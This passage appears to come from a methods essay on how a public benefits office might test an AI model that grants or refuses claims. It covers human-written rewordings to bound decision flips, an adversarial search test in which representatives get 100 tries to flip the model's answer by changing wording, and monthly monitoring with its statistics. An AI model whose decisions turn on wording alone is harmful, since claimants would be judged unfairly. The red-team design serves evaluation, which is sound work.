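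Each case gets one rewording, because extra versions of the same case do little to tighten a bound that covers the whole caseload. A caseworker who never handled the claim writes it from the original form or interview, without seeing the model's answers. If the claimant used an interpreter, a second interpreter translates the statement again. Another caseworker then checks that both versions contain the same facts before anyone runs the model. If writing takes 15 minutes and checking takes five, 6,300 cases need 2,100 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A model could write the rewordings in an afternoon, but the office would then be testing its model on another model's prose instead of on wording written by people.

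The office runs each version of a pair once, with the settings it will use in practice, and counts any disagreement between the two answers as a flip. Run-to-run instability may have caused some of these flips, so the test, if anything, overstates the effect of wording. Nobody may remove a pair afterwards because its rewording looks unfair. A reply that the software can't read also counts as a flip. If the model declines to answer either version, the office leaves that pair out of the total. A model that declines on a fifth of the pairs would therefore need 7,875 pairs to produce 6,300 usable ones.

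The caseworkers who write the rewordings can also record how they would decide each claim. Comparing their decisions with the original official's gives the office a human disagreement rate on the same 6,300 claims, which is most of what it needs to compare the model with its own staff.

The **search test** needs a separate sample and a stated limit on tries. The office draws 300 claims at random and gives them to people who represent employers and claimants for a living, along with drafting software. They get 100 tries per claim to change the model's answer, and see "grant" or "refuse" after each one. They may change words, order and layout, but not facts or arguments. Reviewers who don't know the model's answers then decide whether each successful draft means the same as the original.

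If nobody flips any of the 300 claims, the upper bound on the share that a search of that size could flip is 1%. If lawyers contest 6,000 claims a year and search as hard on each, up to 60 could still depend on the draft they chose, which is more than the ceiling for ordinary rewording. The number of tries also limits what the search can find. 100 random tries have a 95% chance of finding a draft that flips a claim if 3% of possible drafts would, but less than a 10% chance if only 0.1% would. A skilled searcher should do better than random.

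The office should write down in advance what it will do if a flip is confirmed. A reasonable rule is that a single confirmed flip keeps all contested claims with caseworkers, while the model may still handle uncontested ones. Every refusal goes to a caseworker either way.

To monitor the system, staff reword 100 recently decided claims each month and run them again. A check of this size will probably catch a serious fault but miss a slow decline. If a fault has raised the flip rate to 2%, the check has an 87% chance of showing at least one flip. If the rate has only doubled, from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance is 18%.

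The office should also be careful about reading trends into the numbers. Pan and colleagues reanalysed company reports of each time a self-driving car left autonomous mode during tests in California. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall slightly over time. But the reports varied from month to month about twice as much as a simple random model predicts, and after allowing for that, the researchers couldn't tell whether the rate had really fallen. Overturned benefit decisions probably come in clusters too, since a bad template or new rule can affect many claims in the same month.

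**Changes.** An office should test again whenever the model version, prompt or workflow changes. Arbel and Hoffman instead suggest letting companies name a model in a contract and treating that name as covering later versions unless the contract says otherwise. That may suit two firms that accept the risk, but an office should buy the version it tested. It can reuse its 6,300 pairs to test a replacement if the vendor has never seen them, which saves most of the cost. It should still draw new cases every year, because claims and rules change.

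### What a pass would leave unproved

A model could pass all these tests and still misread the law the same way every time. The office has to check for that separately, by comparing the model's decisions with those of experienced staff and with the appeal tribunal's rulings.

The search result holds for 100 tries by people who saw only the decision. It doesn't extend to a firm that spends a year on the problem or obtains a copy of the model.

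The ceiling is also an average, and the 40 people could all belong to one group. Suppose 8% of claimants use an interpreter. A sample of 3,000 would include about 240 of them, and if none of their claims flipped, the upper bound for that group would be 1.25%. The office decides about 3,200 such claims a year, and 1.25% of those is 40. The test therefore can't rule out that every flip happens to a claimant who uses an interpreter. To hold that group to the same ceiling, the office would have to reword about 3,000 of the group's claims, nearly all that it receives in a year.
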